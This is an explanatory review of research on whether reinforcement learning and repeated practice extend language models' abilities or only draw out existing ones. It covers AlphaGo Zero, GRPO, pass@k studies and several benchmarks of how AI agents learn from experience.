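Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A neural network looks at the board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaGo Zero plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

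loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The network's move probabilities are p, and the search's are π. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The network therefore learns to predict winners and to choose the moves the search would choose. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

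The parameters and the moves were random at first. But every game has a winner, so even two very weak players produce a useful score, and each side always faces an opponent of its own strength.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After about three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

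The 100–0 result overstates what self-play contributed, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver's team found that one design change added over 600 Elo points and another about 600 more, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The final AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points. In a better comparison, the team trained a second network with the new design to predict moves from human games. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Master, which used human data with the same algorithm and design, also lost to AlphaGo Zero.

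AlphaGo Zero clearly demonstrates that practice can add ability, because its network started with random parameters and so had no hidden skill at Go for training to bring out. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to favour previously unknown variations. Unlike human beginners, who learn the capturing pattern called a ladder early, it learned ladders much later in its training.

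The result depends on exact rules and an exact score, which let the program simulate as many games as it needed and determine the winner of each. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without lookahead and 5,185 with it, so searching during play added more than 2,000 points.

### Training language models on checkable answers

Mathematics and programming also offer fairly exact scores. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run a piece of code against tests. Researchers call training on such scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before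 this training began.

In the simplest version, the model gets only a score of 1 or 0 at the end of its response, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call an outcome-level reward. To turn it into a learning signal, a common method known as GRPO has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others:

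signal = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the correct attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0 and the average is 0, so every signal is 0 as well, and the problem teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed, but then there is less left to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also work out how often a group of G attempts will contain both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is

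1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

The model learns least from the problems it most needs to learn to solve, because they rarely give a signal. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a signal 99% of the time. This falls to 15% for a problem it solves 2% of the time, and to less than 1% for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

In Go, a weak player can learn from an equally weak opponent, but an equation's difficulty does not adjust to the solver's ability. The limit is not absolute, because the proof covers only the part of each update that comes from the reward on the hard problem itself. Practice on easier problems also changes the parameters, and may make the harder one solvable.

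### Counting successes over many attempts

If training can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, its main effect might be to make rare successes common. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem, if attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 gives the model 256 attempts and counts the problem as solved if any of them is right.

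In a hypothetical example, a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves 70 of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Training makes the model much better for someone who takes its first answer, but someone who can check 256 answers and keep a correct one would do better with the base model. The trained model reliably solves 70 problems that the base model solved only rarely, and it no longer solves 30 others that the base model also solved rarely. It solves no problems that the base model could never solve.

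### Evidence that training draws out existing ability

Yue and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models when they tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning capacity beyond that of the base model. The trained models were better with few attempts, but the base models caught up when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly makes a model more efficient at finding lines of reasoning it already had.

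In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on 120 problems from four years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
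| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training nearly doubled the score on a single attempt, but the advantage had disappeared by 256 attempts. The trained model's responses were also much more alike. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. The trained model most often opened with some version of "Alright, I have this problem".

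If the base model already has the ability, choosing better among its possible responses might reveal it without any training. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du (2025) tried this with *power sampling*, which further favours whole responses that the model already gives a higher probability. If a model gives one solution twice the probability of another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable. Karan and Du reported results close to those of reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems easier than AIME.

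The method did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on three base models. On MATH-500 it gained 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and more responses became repetitive or ended without an answer. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so a longer limit might have helped. Even so, exaggerating a base model's preferences seems unlikely to substitute for training on hard problems.

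In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that a base model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. The base model had chosen the most probable token at every step. When the researchers instead sampled it 64 times on each problem, it solved each of the 29 at least once.

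The base model already solved these problems on 23.5% of single attempts, and one failure was enough for a problem to be included. The result is good evidence that training made the model more reliable on easy problems, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

Some of the improvement in a related model was in formatting answers, not in mathematics. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags, which the untrained model often left out. In one word problem about DVDs, it correctly worked out the answer, 7, but got no credit. Du and colleagues therefore scored the answers both with and without the format requirement.

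| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Correct, required format | Correct, any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After a short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, internal signals adjusted | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Accuracy more than tripled by the official score, but rose by about three points when format was ignored, well within the uncertainty of the test. For the last row, the researchers took the untrained model and directly strengthened, during use, the internal features that training had strengthened most. These mainly concerned things like paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. The untrained model then matched the trained one on all three measures.

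Worked examples in the prompt could also replace some of the training. In one comparison, they raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved 97% of reinforcement learning's gain on GSM8K but only 36% on MATH-500. Power sampling showed a similar pattern, which suggests that results from easy problems make training look more like elicitation than it is.

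### Evidence that training adds ability

Longer training may do more. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Du and colleagues also improved their results somewhat by continuing their own short run, which had levelled off because the training schedule kept shrinking the updates. When they restarted it with updates of constant size and trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from a baseline of 30.0% to 40.8%. The figures fit a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems.

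This cannot be only a change in format. But the base model was not sampled many times on those problems, so it may also have been able to solve them occasionally. The 29-problem check used a different model.

Their analysis of the models' internal features gives a slightly different picture of what training changes. They found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic, and removing them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. The base model already had these features, but their activity faded as it wrote, whereas the trained model had learned to keep using them through a whole solution. Holding the features at a fixed level in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had gained in that comparison.

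Cai and colleagues targeted the problems on which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each of about 1,950 training problems. They then selected some problems that it solved only after dozens of attempts, and some just beyond its ability, and had a stronger model write solutions. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, using between 20 and 43 problems at a time, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solutions were meant to help the model succeed occasionally, so that practice would have some successes to reinforce. They went through the whole cycle three times.

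The study tested the curriculum on five models, using AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary training varied widely, however. For Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary training and rose to 88.0% with the curriculum. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, ordinary training did slightly better than the curriculum.

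The paper reports 538 cases in which a starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum models solved 226 of them. The total unsolved fell by 188, to 350, so the curriculum models must also have failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. These counts are a little doubtful, because the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for one model while its percentages imply about 53.

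This is the most direct evidence here that training can extend the range of problems a model solves, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from practice. None of the reported comparisons includes a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. A few dozen solutions might have been enough to teach the model new methods, or to bring out methods it already knew.

Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 on a single attempt in Cai and colleagues' tests, but the base version of the same model solved 76.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Different prompts or length limits presumably explain most of this gap. If so, the model may already have been able to solve, under better conditions, some of the problems it had seemed unable to solve, and part of the 9.8-point gain would be elicitation.

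### A few hundred choices in each solution

Zhang and colleagues studied the choices within a solution, whereas both sides of this dispute treat a solution as a single thing that the base model either has or lacks. They ran the base Qwen3-4B and its trained counterpart side by side on the same text. The base model wrote each next token unless the two models disagreed on the most probable one, in which case they used the trained model's.

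The models differed at only about 4% of positions. Yet this hybrid solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one:

(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5% of the gain

The first borrowed word was always "Alright". Making the base model begin with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain looks like pure elicitation. The word probably steers the model towards a more careful style of solution.

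The later choices added another 5.2 points, and they were much harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%. Keeping the "Alright" opening and using the base model's most probable token wherever the two models differed reached only 14.7%. In the successful solutions the researchers examined, three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, and very few were to words like "Wait".

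About 4% of the hybrid's token choices came from the trained model. Its responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so that was about 250 choices in each, too many for the hybrid's success to show that the base model could succeed unaided. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it could not reliably choose how to continue at these points, and training had taught the other model something about how to do so.

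Suppose a solution needs 30 good choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the chance at each point to 95%, the model will succeed 21% of the time. The solution was practically out of the base model's reach, even though it could already make each of the choices. Reinforcement learning on that problem alone could not in practice have produced the improvement, because the model would almost never have had a success to reinforce. It would have had to learn the choices on easier problems where they also come up.

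The hybrid kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model is less certain. This shows that the trained model's choices can help on problems it rarely solves alone, so its pass@256 understates what it learned. The result doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, because the hybrid combines two models.

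### Whether pass@256 measures ability or luck

Failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model with no successes in 256 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/256) = 0.0116

A language model that samples from all possible tokens gives every text some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution, so "beyond the base model" can only mean beyond what the base model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

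Succeeding once in 256 attempts is weak evidence too. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 256 attempts at each problem, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer on 22.6% of problems. If a little reasoning narrowed each answer to 100 possibilities, guessing among them would raise that to 92.4%.

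Guessing could account for much of the base model's late catch-up. After 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B still had 47.5% of the AIME problems unsolved. Another 128 random guesses would solve 12% of those, adding nearly 6 points. The base model gained 9 points and the trained model 4. This is only a rough comparison, because real models don't guess at random and they repeat their mistakes. But the base model gave more distinct final answers, 9.4 in 16 responses against 8.0 for the trained model, so it had more chances to hit the right number by accident.

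The same doubt applies to the curriculum results. Before training, Qwen3-8B had a pass@256 of 12.2% on AIME 2025, below the expected score from random guessing. Such a model could improve a good deal just by answering more often or giving more varied answers.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps to rule out luck, and Yue and colleagues examined both. According to Cai and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) included the reasoning in their measure and came to a more favourable view of reinforcement learning. A high success rate also helps to rule out luck. The base model that solved the 29 GSM8K problems on 23.5% of single attempts can't have been guessing, whereas one success in 256 could easily be a guess.

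Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can use a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts, but a student without an answer key would need another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer. Across the four years of AIME problems, the base Qwen3-4B produced a correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 30.0% of problems, but its most common answer was correct on only 16.7%. For the trained model, the figures were 40.0% and 25.8%. Someone relying on the most common answer would therefore miss a large share of the problems that pass@k counts as solved.

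### Where practice can be repeated

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems would come to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They wrote that human data can take a system only so far, and that going further requires experience the system generates itself. AlphaGo Zero is an obvious precedent, but it played about 19 games a second for three days in a perfectly accurate simulator.

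Dwarkesh Patel doubts that most work can provide this kind of practice. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A programming task is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the code. It is easy to check whether an order on a website went through, but the task isn't grindable because the website will detect and block a thousand automated shoppers.

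Patel thinks this helps to explain why models were improving more slowly at using computers than at coding or mathematics. He also mentions other possible reasons, such as a shortage of good visual training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence. The obstacle may also be temporary, because developers can build copies of common applications for agents to practise on, and models that are good at programming could make the copies much cheaper to build.

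Building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign would be harder to copy. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can go back and change one decision to see whether it mattered. Under the group method, a single attempt is its own average, so its signal is zero whether it succeeds or fails. Other methods can estimate the average differently, but they still need enough comparable experience. People seem to manage with much less, and Patel concludes that models would need far better sample efficiency to learn such work directly.

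AI companies are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will give models general skills that carry over to tasks they haven't trained on directly. Patel calls this an open empirical question. The short training runs by Du and colleagues are one small piece of evidence against it. Training on GSM8K raised a model's score on MATH-500 by 13 points when the answer had to be in the required format, but by only 3 points when any format was accepted. Most of the improvement on MATH-500 therefore came from learning to format the answer correctly.

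## Tests of whether AI agents improve with experience

An ordinary benchmark is a set of unrelated problems, and the system starts afresh on each one. A strong model can score well using only the knowledge it had before the test, so the score doesn't measure how quickly it learns. Presenting the same problems in a series doesn't help much, because the benchmark's designers usually chose them to be independent, and solving the first ten is little help with the eleventh.

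A system's scores may rise through a series of problems only because the later problems are easier. A test of learning needs problems that share something the system can't know in advance, and feedback that lets the system learn it. Testers also need to know how well the system would have done on each problem without the earlier ones.

### Measuring what experience adds

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six series of tasks along these lines, from fixing bugs in software to forecasting a furniture shop's sales. They ran every system in two ways. In one, it worked through the series and kept whatever its memory allowed. In the other, it met each problem with no memory of the rest. The *gain* is the difference:

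gain = score with experience − score without experience

A hard problem lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of difficulty. It also removes the advantage of a model that was strong to begin with. To average over tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (with − without) / (maximum − without)

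Suppose an agent averages 0.55 with experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1.0. It gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 0.25. A stronger agent that averages 0.80 with and without experience has a gain of zero. This measure is already familiar to physics teachers. Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of six thousand students who took mechanics tests before and after a course.

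### A database that changes halfway

In one of the six series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores

1 − (queries used / 15)

Nobody tells the agent how the database is organised. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, such as "vrf" for verified purchases. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One column of average ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

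The eighth question is how many verified purchases were in electronics. An agent that has already found the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent without that experience needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80. It loses far more than those extra queries take off its score if it misreads the database and gives a wrong answer.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the original dates disappear. One table is labelled "legacy" and loses some of its rows, and a new table replaces it. An agent that relies on its earlier notes may not get an error message, because its old query for electronics prices still runs but returns the wrong prices. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents stick to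 early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a total of 6.5 out of 40 without its history and 15.0 with it. Much of the difference came from fewer scores of zero. Its scores with the history did not rise steadily from one question to the next.

### A plain record against memory systems

The simplest form of memory in the study left the full history in the model's context. Another gave the model a notepad where it could write and revise its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracted short memories and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updated a "playbook" after each problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, kept one long conversation and summarised it as it grew.

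The last column of this table applies the formula to the raw scores for the database task.

| Model and memory | Normalised gain, six tasks | Normalised gain, database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 11% |
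| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 19% |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest overall gain, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method outperforms purpose-built memory systems. It clearly outperformed the notepads and ACE, which was also the most expensive system. Its advantage over Mem0 is less clear, because Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used GPT-5.4 and was not tested with Sonnet. Claude Code's overall result was within the margin of error of the highest, and it did much better than Sonnet with its full history on the database task.

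Memory sometimes made agents perform worse. In a poker series, the agent played 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet, and the opponent changed several times. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stake) when it had no memory of earlier hands, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. In the sales task, one agent reacted to its latest score and neglected several years of evidence. After scoring 0.945, it decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales. When its score slipped to 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year.

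A system can also show a high gain because it did badly without experience, so gain and score need to be read together. In one series, agents had to predict survival rates for a fictional disease from a succession of differently biased studies. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve systems and the lowest score. Its predictions were less accurate than giving every group of patients the study's average, but they were even less accurate without the notes. The baselines are also a little uncertain, because Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once without experience. Their margins of error for each task leave out this uncertainty, because they treated the baseline score as exact.

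Sonnet 4.6 with its full history gained most in the sales task, about 71% by the normalised measure. Each problem there showed only one shop's sales for the past year, so an agent that kept the earlier figures had far more data for estimating how fast demand was growing. Sonnet gained about 24% in a task that required listing the radio transmitters using a band of frequencies, including any that had gone silent since an earlier scan. An agent needs a record of past scans to know about the silent transmitters, and a plain one is enough. No system learned much from the disease task, which required combining evidence from studies with different variables and biases, although human experts had judged that the underlying pattern could be learned.

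### Replaying an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a more discouraging result in July 2026. Its *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test in which agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game where a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Few people have written about the game, so models are unlikely to have learned good strategies for it in training.

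The agents played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and their instructions encouraged them to take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the score, so the agents could use the rest to experiment. An experienced human player had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far lower and showed no improvement with practice. They did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

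The agents failed to learn to limit fatigue. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day, not many more than the 5 they would get from random play. The agents also experimented very little with different decks, although the best deck might score twice as high as the worst.

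An agent that doesn't improve may be failing to work out the lessons of its experience, or failing to apply them. To distinguish between these, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, the agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives but were still far behind the expert. This suggests that failing to apply the lessons was a large part of the problem.

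That conclusion depended partly on how the guide was written. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a new version of the guide from late July that recommended a specific deck and gave explicit steps for reaching a high score. This version raised scores more than the first guide had. But a player following such steps has less to work out, so the result is mainly evidence that models can follow good instructions.

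The July update also introduced a "learning score", a gain in the sense already defined. It compares an agent's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score in a separate run of only two playthroughs, where it knows that both count. Both scores are the better of two attempts, so luck should raise both equally.

Harness settings affected scores about as much as the original guide did. When the harness summarised the agent's record earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, concluded that the set-up did not bring out the agents' full ability. It found contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in the agents' notes, and suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI accepted the general criticism but declined that suggestion,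 because it wants to measure how well agents manage their own notes.

Results from newer models have made July's headline finding out of date. At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Extending practice to 18 playthroughs added little.

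### Whether finding one powerful card is learning

GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models on EBR-bench, helped by one card that let it avoid much of the usual trouble with fatigue and travel. Since its release, Epoch AI has occasionally seen leading models match the best human score, which is all 21 objectives. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September. It considered the tactic legitimate, and its best human player had used it too, but it wanted to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick".

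If Astra discovered the card's power by playing, wrote it down and used it in later games, it learned from experience. If it understood the card as soon as it read the text, it was using reasoning ability it already had, and its score would have been high without practice. Earlier models had played the card without exploiting it fully, so the tactic wasn't obvious, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing Astra's scores after two and ten playthroughs with the card allowed would settle the question, but Epoch AI's account of the jump doesn't include that comparison.

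Even if Astra learned the tactic through practice, the tactic let it avoid using the skills the game was meant to test. It could still have been poor at managing fatigue in a game without that card. The ban therefore makes sense for a benchmark of broad learning. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so their earlier results remain roughly comparable.

### Professional work with a second chance

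The 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* resemble jobs in which one assignment builds on another. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. More than 50 professionals wrote the tasks, which cover 89 roles.

In one task, the agent works for a team whose computer chips use an old version of an open-source processor design. It first identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then investigates a suspect counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the result for a security review, and writes a list of known errors for customers. Later levels draw on the earlier findings. An agent passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items.

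Seventeen combinations of model and harness took the whole exam twice. In the first trial, agents could submit only once per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of the checklist it had fallen short on and could revise its work once. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, completing 42.2% of levels in the first trial and 47.7% in the second. The median improvement across the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

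In the 47.7% figure, levels the agent never reached count as failures. Based on the published pass rates, Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels in the second trial and passed 286 of them, or about three-quarters. It passed about 86% of the level-one assignments and 85% of the level-four assignments it reached, although the tasks in which it reached level four may have been the easier ones.

Improving a piece of work through revision is weaker evidence of learning than doing better on a new task. Feedback shows the agent where to look, and a correction may apply only to that document, whereas on a new task the agent has to recognise for itself which earlier lesson applies. A second attempt also makes a pass more likely even if the agent has learned nothing, just as pass@k rises with k. Passing one level unlocks others, so a single successful revision can add several levels to the total.

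The exam includes new assignments, but comparing its two trials doesn't isolate what agents carried over to them. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and proposes a baseline that erases the harness's stored knowledge before each task and keeps everything else the same. Without that baseline, the completion rates don't show how much agents gained from learning. An agent could pass a later level because it had learned something, because it could reuse a file from an earlier level, or because the model was good enough to pass anyway.

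The choice of harness made a bigger difference than the feedback. Six models took the exam in two harnesses for running agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the second trial, they completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain some of that difference, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

### Scores that rise for hours

Agents look like much better learners in a study from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 difficult problems, such as optimising software, proving theorems and analysing scientific data. The agents could run their own tests at any time, and could also submit their work to a judge that returned scores or comments.

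Averaged over all 134 tasks, scores followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score at which the curve levels off, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β controls how steep the rise is. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1. The score is then 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve, so each further doubling of time brings a smaller improvement.

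The real averages fitted curves of this kind very closely. Claude Opus 4.8's average rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after twelve, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. The pattern held in smaller experiments lasting 28 and 72 hours. The researchers could use the first six and a half hours of a 12-hour run to predict the rest of the average curve to within about a point.

A regular curve isn't enough to show learning, because S(t) records the best score so far. That score can never fall, and an agent that keeps trying will sometimes beat it by luck. Averaging also smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual tasks. Several other S-shaped formulas fitted nearly as well, so the exact equation matters less than the steady rise.

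To check for luck, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to use 12 hours on 17 tasks: working continuously, or making six two-hour attempts from scratch, with only the best one counting. Continuous work scored 43.0 and the repeated attempts 36.1, so continuing helped more than repeated chances did. Learning may not explain the whole gap, because restarting discarded unfinished work as well as any lessons, and a large program may take more than two hours to build.

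In one 12-hour run, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which noticeably improved its best score. Partway through, feedback showed that the largest remaining error concerned the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that for an hour, and its score for that part rose from 64 to 89. It learned a good deal about this problem, but the run doesn't show whether this would help it with another.

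The ByteDance team also reports that agents' "learning speed" has doubled about every three months since September 2025. The team measured how many points agents gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models made similarly poor first attempts, so the trend cannot be explained by newer models starting with better answers. But a model could also gain more points in two hours by writing code faster or making fewer mistakes while carrying out a plan, without being better at drawing lessons from feedback.

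### Improving one piece of work and carrying lessons to the next

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took both tests in mid-2026. Their scores rose steadily on EdgeBench but stayed flat on EBR-bench. Since the same models took both tests, the difference must come from the tasks or the conditions.

In most EdgeBench tasks, the agent improves a single piece of work. It can save its best version, change one part, and undo the change if the score drops, so it can keep an improvement even if it never works out why it helped. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts from the beginning. Only the agent's notes and the harness's summaries carry over, so the agent has to turn what happened in one game into advice that still applies in the next. Both kinds of record are part of s, the stored material in the update rule, but a half-finished program can raise a score directly, while a note helps only if the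 agent applies it correctly.

The tests also differ in the feedback they give. EdgeBench's judge evaluates each submission, and its comments often point to what is wrong. Agents playing Earthborne Rangers have to discover which objectives count, and a poor result after a long game could be due to the deck, the route or any of dozens of moves.

This explanation fits EdgeBench's eight games and simulators less well, because agents play many different episodes and have to refine their strategy between them. Their average scores also rose, but the curve again records the best result so far, and with many episodes to choose from, some of that rise could be luck. A better test would give the same agent a series of related problems, let it improve its work on each one, and compare it with an agent that starts every problem afresh.

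### Research agents with and without a past

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether AI agents improve with experience. Five agents worked through series of three to five machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, and the other started each problem without them. The problems in a series had useful features in common, but no solution would work unchanged on the next problem.

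If agents are good at improving a piece of work but poor at carrying lessons over, fresh agents should catch up by the deadline, and on the whole they did. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced agents led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced agents were still ahead.

The table shows the experienced agent's advantage in points. The speed measure averages an agent's best score so far over the whole time limit.

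| Agent | Speed | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

An agent can improve a lot on the speed measure without improving its final score. Suppose two agents both finish a 30-minute run with a score of 80, but one reaches it after 5 minutes and the other after 15, and both score 0 until then. The first averages 67 over the run and the second 40.

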